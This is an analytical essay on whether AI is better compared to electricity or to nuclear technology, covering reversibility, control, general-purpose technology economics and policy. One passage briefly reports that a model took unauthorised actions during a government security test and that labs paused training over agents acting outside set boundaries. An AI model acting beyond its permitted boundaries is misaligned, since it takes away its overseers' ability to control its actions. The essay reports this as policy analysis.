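# Is AI like electricity or like nuclear power? What each comparison implies about reversibility and control

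## The two comparisons and four meanings of "reversible"

Electricity and nuclear technology are two of the most popular comparisons in arguments about how societies should handle artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told G20 ministers that refusing AI would be about as bad an idea for a country as refusing electricity a century ago, according to IANS's *Rejecting AI like rejecting electricity* (2026). The American investor Warren Buffett compared AI to nuclear technology in an interview with CNBC. He said Columbus could always turn round and go home, "but the genie is out of the bottle", according to IBTimes UK's *Warren Buffett Compares the Risks of the Rapid Rise of AI*.

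Altman wanted the ministers to see AI as a service they could adopt on their own terms. They could write their own regulations and choose between building data centres and renting them, but using AI was "not negotiable". Buffett wanted people to conclude that the moment for turning back had passed. CFi.CN's *巴菲特警示AI如核武器* (2026), a Chinese notice of Buffett's death that December, put his view in much the same terms, saying that AI development is hard to reverse once it begins. Altman sells AI, and Buffett told shareholders in 2024 "I don't know anything about AI", as Fox Business' *Warren Buffett compares AI to nuclear weapons, warns of scamming potential* reported. Their remarks are therefore very little evidence about the technology, though they state two common attitudes clearly.

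Altman and Buffett also agree that there is no way back. Altman used electricity, which most people think of as having an off switch, to argue that a country has no sensible way of doing without the technology. Apart from whether this is good news, they differ on what they think can't be undone. Altman meant a country's adoption of a technology, while Buffett meant the technology's spread. He complained that all decades of thought about nuclear weapons had achieved was to go from one country having them to eight, "going on nine". Using "reversible" for both causes a good deal of confusion.

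### How an analogy argues

People who argue by analogy expect a new thing to lead to the same result as a familiar one because the two share some features. This reasoning works only if the shared features are the ones that produced the result in the familiar case.

The researcher Matthijs Maas discusses a good example in *AI is Like…*, a review that lists 55 analogies for AI. In software security, people who find a flaw often publish it, and publication has traditionally helped defenders more than attackers. Some people wanted to publish AI research that criminals might misuse for the same reason, so that defenders could prepare. But publication helps in software because someone can then write a patch, a small correction to the program, for users to install. Many of the weaknesses that AI exploits are in society. If AI makes it easy to imitate a relative's voice on the telephone, nobody can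 patch people's willingness to trust that voice.

The images of the switch and the genie need the same check. A lamp goes dark because it depends on a constant supply through a wire, and someone can cut the wire. Anyone who infers that people can switch AI off has to show that AI depends on a similar supply and that someone can cut it off. Nuclear permanence has several largely unrelated causes. Radioactive waste stays dangerous because engineers have no practical way to speed up its decay. Bombs stay in the world because the knowledge of how to build them survives and some governments want to keep them. AI has nothing like radioactive decay, so comparing it to waste is weak. But the knowledge of how to build AI does survive, and governments do want AI, so there is some basis for comparing it to the spread of the bomb.

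Critics of an analogy must also show that the differences they cite affect the disputed conclusion. Pointing out that AI models contain no uranium and do not explode is not enough.

Maas suggests that an analogy cannot really be "wrong", only more or less suitable for some purpose. That seems right when someone uses an analogy to make a subject vivid or to suggest questions, but too generous when they draw a prediction from it, because a prediction is either true or false. For example, someone might say that AI is like electricity, so we can turn it off if it goes badly. The claim that we can turn it off is true or false, even though the comparison itself may be neither.

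### What electricity, nuclear technology and AI are

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Television and the electronic computer, for example, both came later and depend on it. "Electricity" can mean the switch on a household's wall or a country's system of power stations and transmission lines, which takes decades to build, and speakers move between the two meanings without saying so. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, told the same G20 meeting to treat AI like roads, electricity and the internet, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Tech leaders urge G20 to embrace AI despite risks*. Countries build all three and then rely on them, which makes them hard to give up.

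"Nuclear" covers both nuclear power and nuclear weapons. Both use a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits the nucleus of a uranium or plutonium atom, releasing energy and more neutrons that split further nuclei. In a power reactor, operators hold this reaction at a steady rate and use the heat to make steam and drive a generator. In a weapon, the designers make the reaction grow as fast as they can, so that the energy comes out in around a millionth of a second. Ordinary reactor fuel cannot explode like a bomb, because it contains too little fissile material, the uranium or plutonium able to sustain the chain reaction. But the supply chains overlap. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can enrich it further for weapons, and reactors produce plutonium as they run. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore applies safeguards, keeping accounts of nuclear material and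 sending inspectors to detect any diversion to weapons.

Speakers often blur the two, and so do policy proposals. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an essay on how nuclear analogies steer AI policy, Gibbons (2026) judges that the comparison with weapons has prevailed over its rivals. Yet people use nuclear precedents to support quite different policies. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to race towards advanced AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders had called for something like an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI, which would mean inspection. The IAEA oversees mostly civilian nuclear material. Someone who hears only that AI is "like nuclear" could therefore support either proposal.

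The two comparisons also overlap, because nuclear power is a way of making electricity. France, for example, gets most of its electricity from nuclear fission. Anyone who contrasts electricity as safe with nuclear technology as dangerous probably has weapons or a reactor accident in mind, and should say which.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers through training, in which computers run many examples through the network and, after each batch, adjust the numbers slightly to bring the output closer to what the developers want. The final numbers, called the model weights, are stored as a large computer file. Anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model. Unlike plutonium or electric current, the weights can be copied while the original stays where it was.

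Reversibility therefore depends a good deal on who holds the file. ChatGPT is a hosted model, which people use over the internet while OpenAI keeps the weights, so OpenAI can refuse a customer, alter the model or take it offline. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot delete the copies. Reversibility also depends on what the model can do. A person can read a chatbot's text and ignore it, but an AI agent carries out many-step tasks by itself, using software and online services, so it may already have sent a message or changed a file by the time a person looks.

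### Four senses of "reversible"

People who ask whether a technology is reversible may be asking about any of four things.

*Stopping* means shutting down a particular machine or system. *Withdrawal* means that a company or country gives up a technology it has adopted. *Containment* means limiting who has a technology, or taking it back after it has spread. *Repair* means undoing damage or compensating for it.

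Cars show how much these four meanings can differ. A driver can stop a car in seconds by braking and turning off the engine. Withdrawal from cars would be slow and expensive for a suburb with no buses, where all the shops are several miles away. Containment of cars in general is hopeless by now, since factories on most continents make them, although a manufacturer can recall a faulty model because it knows roughly where the cars are. Repair depends on what the car hit. A garage can fix a dented door, but an insurer can only compensate the family of a dead pedestrian.

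A technology can also be hard to stop but easy to withdraw. Nobody can stop a firework in mid-flight, but a town can give up fireworks next year without much trouble. So knowing whether something can be stopped is almost no help in judging whether it can be withdrawn, and people who move from one question to the other usually don't notice that they have changed the subject.

These meanings can also affect one another over time. Being able to stop a machine quickly and reliably limits the damage that needs repair, but it may also make people more comfortable depending on the machine, which makes it harder to give up. A car is easier to stop than a runaway horse, which is partly why people were willing to build suburbs around cars.

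### Who is able to act, and whether they would

Something is reversible if some action would undo it. Control is about who can take that action and whether they would, so something reversible may still stay as it is because nobody who could undo it wants to.

A state can take its warheads apart, so withdrawal from nuclear weapons is physically possible, but the governments that keep them have so far been unwilling to give them up. Buffett wanted them to withdraw but could not make it happen. IBTimes UK reported that he would spend his money "in 5 seconds" if it could get three countries permanently out of "the nuclear game", though he admitted that money could not simply remove the threat.

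In the United States the president alone can decide to launch nuclear weapons. Gibbons compares this with the position of people like Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who decide as individuals whether to release a model that could eventually harm millions. The comparison is fair as far as concentration of power goes, but it is between institutions, not machines, since some other nuclear-armed countries have much the same weapons and require more than one person for a launch decision. The consequences are less alike. A launch can kill multitudes within half an hour, while a released model does its harm later, through people who use it for their own purposes. Gibbons cites two experts who find nothing in the nuclear world comparable to a public release. After a release, no one person has control. The company keeps some control if the model is hosted, and gives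 up most of it if the weights are open.

The operator of a kill switch (an emergency means of shutting a system down) also has to know that there is something to stop. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said in September 2026 that AI "makes nuclear weapons look like nothing". He objected to relying on a kill switch because his immediate worry was people using AI to make biological weapons (Osmonbekov, 2026, *'A billion deaths'*). In that case the AI system is working normally and the user is the danger, so an operator without records of what users are doing has no reason to use the switch. Gates added that governments lack the technical expertise in AI that they once built up in nuclear weapons, because private companies developed AI.

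Companies that are able to halt AI development have sometimes done so. Osmonbekov reports that OpenAI paused training for the second time in less than three months while it investigated how to prevent agents from acting outside the boundaries that researchers had set. Anthropic temporarily halted the training of some unreleased models after its Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. Both companies stopped something valuable, but they stopped only the training of future models, for a limited time and by their own choice. Shutting down a service that millions of customers already rely on would cost them far more, so the pauses are only weak evidence that anyone would do it.

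### The stock contrast

In everyday talk, people reduce the two comparisons to the claim that we can just switch electricity off, while the consequences of nuclear technology may last for good. But switching something off is about stopping it, while lasting consequences are about repair, or sometimes containment. The contrast therefore judges electricity by the easiest question and nuclear technology by the hardest ones, which is bound to make electricity look better.

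The contrast is much less clear when we ask the same question about both technologies. A reactor's operators can stop its chain reaction within seconds. When a country shuts a coal-fired power station, much of the carbon dioxide the station emitted will stay in the air for centuries. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of the nuclear warheads they built during the Cold War, none of which was ever detonated in war.

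## The case for comparing AI to electricity

Most of the people who popularized this comparison meant that AI would spread to every industry, as electricity did, and they usually said so to investors or lawmakers. They were not interested in whether AI could be switched off. Economic historians and political scientists have a more careful version, based on how long electricity took to change factories and navies. Their version leads to specific policies, a few of them awkward for people who repeat the popular one.

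### Who made the comparison, and to whom

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the comparison early. In *A New Kind of Mind*, Kelly (2009) proposed adding machine intelligence "wherever we now apply electricity", down to vending machines, shoes and tax returns. He expected this to disrupt life hundreds of times more than electrification had, and he thought the intelligence should ideally be free. By October 2014 he had turned the idea into business advice in the magazine *Wired*. "Everything that we formerly electrified we will now cognitize," he wrote, in a passage reproduced in *The business plans of the next 10,000 startups are easy to forecast* (2014). He expected those start-ups to "Take X and add AI". He pictured AI as a utility, "almost invisible except when it blinks off", which describes a power cut that users do not choose.

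Kelly illustrated the recipe with a pump in a later TED talk, *How AI Can Bring On a Second Industrial Revolution*. A farmer could add electricity to a hand pump to get an electric pump, and can now add AI to get a smart one. Kelly also said that people can steer AI only by embracing it. He thinks the broad direction of technology is inevitable but the details are not. For example, he considers the telephone inevitable, but not the iPhone. On this view, people never had the option of withdrawing from AI, and controlling it means influencing particular products.

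Andrew Ng, who founded Google's AI research project Google Brain, popularized the phrase "the new electricity" for AI. He was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu when he gave the talk *Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity* at Stanford's business school on 25 January 2017. He wanted to give the mid-career managers who hosted him practical advice on what AI would do to their businesses. He told them that electricity "transformed industry after industry 100 years ago" and that AI would now do the same. He struggled to name an industry that AI would leave alone "in the next several years". His best candidate was hairdressing, until a friend who was a robotics professor told him she could build a robot to do his hairstyle.

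Ng took job losses from AI seriously and wanted governments to pay unemployed people to study, though he compared worrying about killer robots to "worrying about overpopulation on the planet Mars", according to Stanford's account of the talk (Lynch, 2017). His slogan became better known than these qualifications. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) reports that a Google search for "AI is the new electricity" in January 2020 returned about 37,000 hits.

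Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, called AI "more profound than, I don't know, electricity or fire" at a town hall hosted by MSNBC and Recode on 19 January 2018, according to Prakash (2023), in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be 'more profound'*. He repeated the line in an interview at Davos in January 2020, which Bloomberg News reported in *Google CEO thinks AI will be more a profound change than fire* (2020), and again on American television in April 2023.

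Pichai ranked AI above electricity by the size of its effects, but two technologies can both have enormous effects without behaving alike. To discuss danger, he used fire, which has a worse reputation than electricity, though both kill people. "Well, it kills people, too," he said of fire in 2018, adding that people had learned to harness it but had to overcome its downsides.

On 11 March 2026, Sam Altman told an infrastructure summit run by the investment company BlackRock that he foresaw a future in which intelligence is a utility, like electricity or water, and "people buy it from us ..." (Dellinger, 2026, *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*). His audience financed power stations and data centres, and OpenAI needs a great many of both. He also said the company wanted to "flood the world with intelligence" (Fortune, 2026).

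By 2 September, Altman was using the comparison at the G20 ministers' meeting to argue against refusing AI. Gizmodo's *AI CEOs Try to Persuade World Leaders* reports that he assured the ministers OpenAI would respect their sovereignty even where it disliked what they did with its systems, since "I don't like everything that people do with electricity either". The American hosts hoped the ministers would sign a pact promising a "hands-off" approach to regulation. Yet Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that in February, at a summit in New Delhi, Altman had proposed an international body for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. He used both comparisons within seven months, depending on whether he was discussing adoption or safeguards.

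### "Too cheap to meter"

In the same March talk where he imagined selling intelligence on a meter, Altman said it should become "too cheap to meter", which he called "an old phrase from the energy industry that didn't quite work". Taken literally, the two ambitions conflict, because a company would not meter something too cheap to be worth measuring.

The old phrase comes from Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran both the country's nuclear weapons programme and its work on nuclear power. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Lewis Strauss* dates his speech to science writers in New York to 16 September 1954. Strauss predicted that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also predicted an end to great famines and a much longer human lifespan.

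Strauss's speech dealt with fission, the process in today's reactors, but he did not name the source of this electricity. Some defenders of the nuclear industry have since said he meant fusion, on which the commission had a secret programme. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter* that he found no evidence for this in Strauss's papers. A few days after the speech, when radio interviewers asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", he repeated the forecast and said he hoped to live to see it. He first discussed fusion in public in 1955, when he called it a very long-range prospect.

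Electricity companies hated the phrase. The president of Cleveland's electricity company called it "a myth", because fuel was only a small part of a customer's bill, so free fuel would not have made electricity free. The trade journal *Electrical World* said it would make bills harder to explain. Few people remembered that Strauss had told the science writers he was speaking for himself.

Altman's slogan for AI as cheap electricity is therefore a failed forecast about nuclear power, which is another sign that the two comparisons are hard to separate. The objection from Cleveland also applies to AI. The electricity for one chatbot answer may cost almost nothing, but someone still has to pay for the chips and the building. Altman more or less conceded this at the G20 meeting, where he said that even with large gains in efficiency, the industry would have to build "much more infrastructure"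 to avoid high prices (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Tech CEOs want the world to embrace AI*). AI companies already charge many customers by the token, a small unit of text, so metered pricing seems the more likely outcome.

Dellinger suspects that calling AI a utility is also a way to prepare governments to subsidise it. Altman had earlier said that the government would probably end up as "the insurer of last resort" for AI, though OpenAI's executives later backed away from suggesting a guarantee. Dellinger's suspicion is reasonable, but it is an inference about Altman's motives.

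### Why a general-purpose technology pays off late

Economists define "general-purpose technology" narrowly, as Ding and Dafoe explain. The technology must be widely used and serve many different purposes. A computer can keep accounts, play films and guide a missile, whereas screws are used in many industries but only to fasten things together. The technology also needs strong complementarities, meaning that most of the benefit comes when people change other technologies to take advantage of it.

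The argument depends mostly on complementarity, meaning that a new technology brings large gains only when other things change with it. A business that simply puts the new technology where the old one was saves a little money. To gain more, it has to change its equipment, retrain its staff and perhaps reorganize the whole operation. No outsider can tell it exactly how, because every industry needs something different. Managers learn by trial and error, then competitors copy what worked. This takes years, and productivity across the economy barely changes until a large share of businesses have done it. An invention can therefore be obviously important for decades before it makes a country much richer.

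The best-known evidence comes from *Computer And Dynamo*, by the economic historian Paul David (1989). In the late 1980s, economists were puzzled that American companies had bought so many computers with so little effect on measured productivity. David pointed out that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, the machines that generate electric current. Edison made his light bulb in 1879, and London and New York had generating stations by 1881. But at the turn of the century, only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical drive in factories, according to an account of David's work in the newsletter Faster, Please.

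The reason was the design of the buildings. A steam-powered factory ran on one huge engine, with belts carrying its motion to every machine, according to History News Network. Owners stacked the work on several floors around the engine, and the belts all ran at the same speed. The first owners to electrify often replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, which saved very little energy. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Owners could then put up light, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines to follow the flow of work. But a steam factory that still ran was worth keeping, so many owners waited until they needed a new building anyway.

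Electric motors supplied just under 5 percent of the horsepower in American factories in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919, according to figures that Ding and Dafoe cite. Electrification's effect on manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s, about four decades after the first generating stations.

Unit drive made it easier to stop a single machine, since a worker could cut its power while the rest kept running. But it also made the switch to electricity harder to reverse. A factory spread out over a single floor, with no shafts, could not go back to steam without rebuilding.

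David himself warned that the parallel between computers and dynamos had many limits if taken literally, though he later defended it against sceptics who thought the two had spread in quite different ways. Steam was also slow to produce gains. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that its nineteenth-century gains came only after 1830, because steam-powered industries were at first such a small part of the economy, as the IMF (2025) recounts. These are good cases, but economists picked them knowing that the technologies had succeeded. Someone listening to Strauss in 1954 might well have expected nuclear power to transform everything too, but it became one more way to generate electricity. Calling AI a general-purpose technology is partly a forecast, although AI already has a much wider variety of uses than nuclear power ever did.

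### Electricity in war

Ding and Dafoe extended the argument to armies and navies. They criticize scholars for treating AI as a single weapon, like the atomic bomb, and see electricity as a better guide. Nuclear fission had a limited set of military uses, mainly bombs, though their effects on strategy were complicated. Militaries used electricity in searchlights, radio, gun controls and submarine motors, and it also powered the factories that supplied them. Britain had 154 aircraft when the First World War began and was building 30,000 a year by the end, and cheap electric power helped make this kind of production possible.

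Almost nobody foresaw how electricity would matter. Popular writers expected death rays. Richard Gatling, the inventor of the Gatling gun, imagined a machine that would bring peace by killing whole armies at the flip of a switch. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and one of electricity's earliest champions, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". By 1914 the British navy relied on it. The American navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it properly, partly because captains disliked a device that let people on shore give them orders at sea.

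Having the device was not enough either. Russia pioneered the jamming of enemy radio in 1904, during its war with Japan, but it lacked the electrical industry and trained engineers to exploit electricity more widely, and fell behind Britain. Altman told the G20 ministers that they could build data centres or rent them. If Ding and Dafoe are right, that choice matters less than whether a country has enough people who know how to use the computing power.

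The study is a little circular as a test of the theory, because economists had built much of the theory on electricity. Ding and Dafoe partly make up for this by comparing electricity with the submarine, which reached navies in the same period but had few other uses. As they expected, the submarine affected naval power sooner and by a much narrower route. Their history also shows that electricity made the world wars more destructive, mostly through ordinary factories and telephones, so people who compare AI to electricity need not think AI is benign.

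### "AI as Normal Technology"

In 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this way of thinking to AI in an essay called *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity in its second sentence. They argue against people who expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, to transform the world within a few years. "Normal" is a slightly unfortunate word for something as important as electricity, and a law professor predicted in a Jotwell review that readers would misinterpret it. By September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had written a guide to clear up the misunderstandings, in which they said that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

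Their central claim is that AI produces its benefits and harms when people deploy it, and that many steps separate deployment from progress in the laboratory. Narayanan gives an example from software in *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference. Researchers develop a language model (a capability), a company builds it into a code editor (a product), and some individuals start making simple apps with it (early adoption). Adaptation comes last, when habits and institutions have changed, perhaps to the point where people routinely have software made just for them. Each step has its own speed limit, and a more capable model mostly helps with the first. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite its obvious drawbacks, because the institutions around it are so hard to reform.

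Governments and companies therefore have many chances to intervene after someone invents a powerful system. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, by which they mean preparing institutions to respond quickly to harms that nobody can predict in detail.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal" technology, don't think "normal" means predictable. Chatbot companions, and the delusions that some users have developed in conversation with chatbots, took most observers by surprise. They also came to accept that there is a good reason AI adoption feels different. People who got the internet in the 1990s waited for computer prices to fall and learned gradually, whereas a new AI feature reaches everyone at once and each user has to decide immediately how to respond. They also decline to make predictions beyond a certain point. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they say, planning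 for an industrial world would have made sense, but trying to predict electricity would have been futile.

Their most important reservation, made in a footnote, is that the whole thesis might be wrong. They say this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones again. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to this, and that outside bottlenecks would hold back the effects anyway. If the thesis is wrong, they expect it will probably be entirely wrong. They planned to finish a book on the subject in late 2026 and publish it in 2027.

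The essay makes an economic case and a safety case, and notes that each needs separate support. The economic case is that adoption will be slow. The safety case is that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, the problem of giving a system the aims its makers intend, and that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The factories David studied are evidence only for the economic case, because a dynamo has no aims for its owner to worry about.

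A 2026 critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that "normal" is hard to accept because AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. That may be true, but it doesn't rebut the argument about speed, because a technology could take fifty years to spread and still change what it means to be human.

### Is AI really spreading slowly?

On the face of it, AI is unlike electricity because it has spread much faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, whereas electric light had reached 3 percent of American homes after twenty years.

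Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". We can infer little about how much people use a tool, or what for, from the fact that they have access to it or have tried it once. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. Most doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

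Some of these numbers are stronger evidence than others. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the 1 percent figure partly reflected a confusing menu, and that use of thinking models jumped once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. That suggests a design change can remove some barriers to use almost immediately. They also argue that ChatGPT's growth slowed after an initial surge, reaching only 200 million users a year later. But by the time they wrote this, OpenAI was reporting about 700 million users a week, so the slowdown was temporary at most.

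Business use gives the comparison with electricity stronger support. In the summer of 2025 fewer than one in ten American firms told the US Census Bureau that they were using AI to produce goods or services. In September 2026 Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that signs of mass job displacement had yet to appear. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who once said AI could replace half of white-collar jobs, was by then calling it a multiplier of jobs. This is what one would expect if access to AI had spread very quickly but firms had not reorganised as quickly. Employment is a crude measure, though, since a company can reorganise a great deal without dismissing anyone.

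People got access to AI quickly because OpenAI could reach anyone who already had a phone and an internet connection, whereas electricity companies had to run a wire to each house. The history of electricity is therefore a poor guide to how fast people can get access to AI, but a better guide to how long they take to reorganize their work around it.

Even the second part could fail, because AI can help with the kind of work that slowed electrification. Factories took decades to adapt because people had to work out new layouts, design new machines and train new engineers, and electric motors didn't help with any of that. According to IANS, Altman told the G20 meeting that work that used to take a start-up three months now takes perhaps 17 minutes with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. He sells Codex, so the figure deserves some scepticism, but a software company doesn't need a new building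 before it changes how it works. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the worst bottlenecks are laws, institutions and competing interests, which code can't remove. That seems right for hospitals and air traffic control, but it is much less clear for software or online services.

Physical limits also remain. The United States has about 4,000 data centres, with more than 3,000 others planned or under construction, according to Associated Press figures cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez. Two-thirds of Americans polled opposed having one in their area, and dozens of local governments in North Carolina, where the ministers were meeting, had adopted moratoriums or tighter zoning rules. Local opposition can slow the spread of a technology, as it has long done with power lines.

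### What policies follow

The economic argument is a good reason for broad access. If the benefits come from millions of people finding uses that the inventor never thought of, a government that restricts AI to a few approved users will lose most of those benefits. Altman adds the political argument that narrow access would concentrate power. But broad access can also make many users dependent on whoever supplies the AI. When the American government promoted adoption at the G20, it wanted the rest of the world to stay "within the American tech ecosystem", according to Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, quoted in Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026).

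Many people also conclude that governments should regulate uses of AI and leave the technology itself alone. A government can ban a dangerous heater without a special law on electricity. Similarly, a doctor who relies on a chatbot already faces malpractice liability and professional codes. Jensen Huang of Nvidia went further and told the ministers not to regulate "hypothetical, theoretical harm", according to Gizmodo.

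One reason for regulating electricity at the point of use is that the supplier can't tell whether the current is running a lathe or a forger's printing press. The parallel with AI is weaker here because the developer of a hosted model can often tell how it is being used, and can refuse. Altman seems to accept that uses are not the only concern. He told the ministers that OpenAI wanted constraints on its own system to prevent catastrophes. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that he also confirmed that the American government had reviewed the company's new model, Astra, in a voluntary process, and said that such work with safety institutes would become more important.

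Governments regulate electricity heavily, which undercuts its use as an argument for regulating AI lightly. In the United States, state commissions approve the prices that many utilities charge and require them to serve every customer in their area. Federal regulators oversee the long-distance grid and enforce reliability standards, and local inspectors check the wiring in buildings under safety codes that date back to the early days of electric light. The industry itself asked for some of this regulation. In 1898 Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's electricity company, called for states to regulate prices in return for protection from competitors. A minister who accepted Altman's comparison could therefore agree to adopt AI and also set up a commission to approve OpenAI's prices.

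Regulating AI prices as we do electricity prices would probably be a mistake, at least for now. Governments regulate electricity prices mainly because a second set of wires down every street would be wasteful, which leaves customers with one supplier. AI customers can choose between several hosted models, and between those and open-weight ones. Rules on reliability and fair access are easier to defend, especially once hospitals or banks depend on a particular model. So the fact that electricity is regulated defeats the claim that AI should escape regulation because it resembles electricity, but it doesn't show which of electricity's rules to copy.

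The last conclusion, that societies will have time to adapt, needs the most caution. The delays in David's history were among factory owners, who had old buildings and customers to think about. Hospitals and governments have similar reasons for moving slowly. Criminals have fewer, and a fraudster who finds that AI writes better emails can start using it the same day. At the same meeting where he compared AI to electricity, Altman warned that some things would "go very wrong with cybersecurity unless people act quite urgently". Slow adoption by defenders would make this worse, because attackers would already be using AI.

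## The case for comparing AI to nuclear technology

People who compare AI to nuclear technology usually fear harm too large to repair, but they may be making any of three comparisons. Some compare AI to nuclear weapons, some compare the AI industry to nuclear power, which is useful but capable of rare and terrible accidents, and others compare AI to the discovery of nuclear fission, which can't be undone. Someone can accept one of these comparisons without accepting the other two, and they lead to quite different views of what people can still stop or undo.

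### What people said, from Musk to Modi

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, made the comparison on Twitter on 3 August 2014, while recommending the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. "We need to be super careful with AI," he wrote. "Potentially more dangerous than nukes." *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) quotes another tweet from that day, in which Musk hoped that people were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. Later that year Musk told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "we are summoning the demon", according to Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*.

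Musk compared AI to nuclear weapons only to convey the size of the danger. His boot loader and demon metaphors express a different fear, that people will lose control to AI itself. Nuclear weapons don't raise that fear because they have no plans of their own.

On 22 May 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, took up the comparison. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which they wrote, said the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for projects to build superintelligence. It proposed that an international authority oversee any project above some level of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a company deployed a model. The founders hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would make this practical. Companies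 could begin voluntarily, and individual countries could follow.

The founders exempted weaker models and said that the risks of the systems then in use seemed comparable to those of other internet technologies. So, read charitably, Altman may be talking about different systems when he invokes electricity in one speech and the IAEA in another. But the founders did not say where the threshold lay, so readers could not tell when an AI system's risks would become comparable to those of nuclear energy.

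Eight days later the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement signed by many leading AI scientists and the heads of several AI companies, including Altman and Amodei. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" (quoted in Klyman and Piliero, 2024, *AI and the A-bomb*). The signatories ranked these risks together but did not claim that AI is like nuclear weapons, though people often cite the statement that way. Their list also included pandemics, and a virus, unlike a warhead, copies itself and has no owner.

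Altman also suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, as Klyman and Piliero report, while António Guterres, the secretary-general of the United Nations, preferred the IAEA as a model. The American commission licenses nuclear power stations and can order them to shut, whereas the IAEA cannot close anything. In September 2026 a candidate to succeed Guterres went further and called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

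Governments have used the comparison to urge speed as well as caution. In February 2025 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons recounts.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic used the nuclear comparison to criticise a single export decision, the American government's plan in January 2026 to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China. At Davos on 20 January, he told Bloomberg's editor-in-chief that this was "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) gives a fuller version, in which he imagined the seller bragging that "Boeing made the casings", presumably to suggest that an American company's share of the business would not make up for the sale.

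Amodei was criticising Nvidia, an investor in Anthropic, but he would also benefit if Chinese competitors had fewer chips. Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that he believed the United States was "many years ahead of China" in making them, so he thought there was a lead worth protecting. But the comparison with selling nuclear weapons is too strong. A chip is closer to the equipment for enriching uranium than to a finished bomb, because the buyer still has most of the work to do. Chips also go out of date within several years, and the seller can refuse to replace them, so selling them is a partly reversible mistake, unlike selling warheads.

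A month later, Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, drew the parallel when he opened an international AI summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. He said that humanity had faced such choices before. "The most powerful example is nuclear power," he said, because people had seen both its destructive force and its benefits, according to the official English text in PMINDIA's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He evidently meant nuclear technology as a whole. But Modi also wanted countries to share AI openly, which few people would propose for bomb designs. He said that open code would let millions of young people make it better and safer, according to PMINDIA's *PM inaugurates India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Modi used the nuclear example to show that a powerful technology can do harm or good, and he drew no lesson from how governments had controlled it.

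In July 2026, participants in an assembly of Nobel laureates at the Vatican signed a declaration on AI and nuclear technology. The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) compares the beginning of the AI age with the dawn of the nuclear age.

### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

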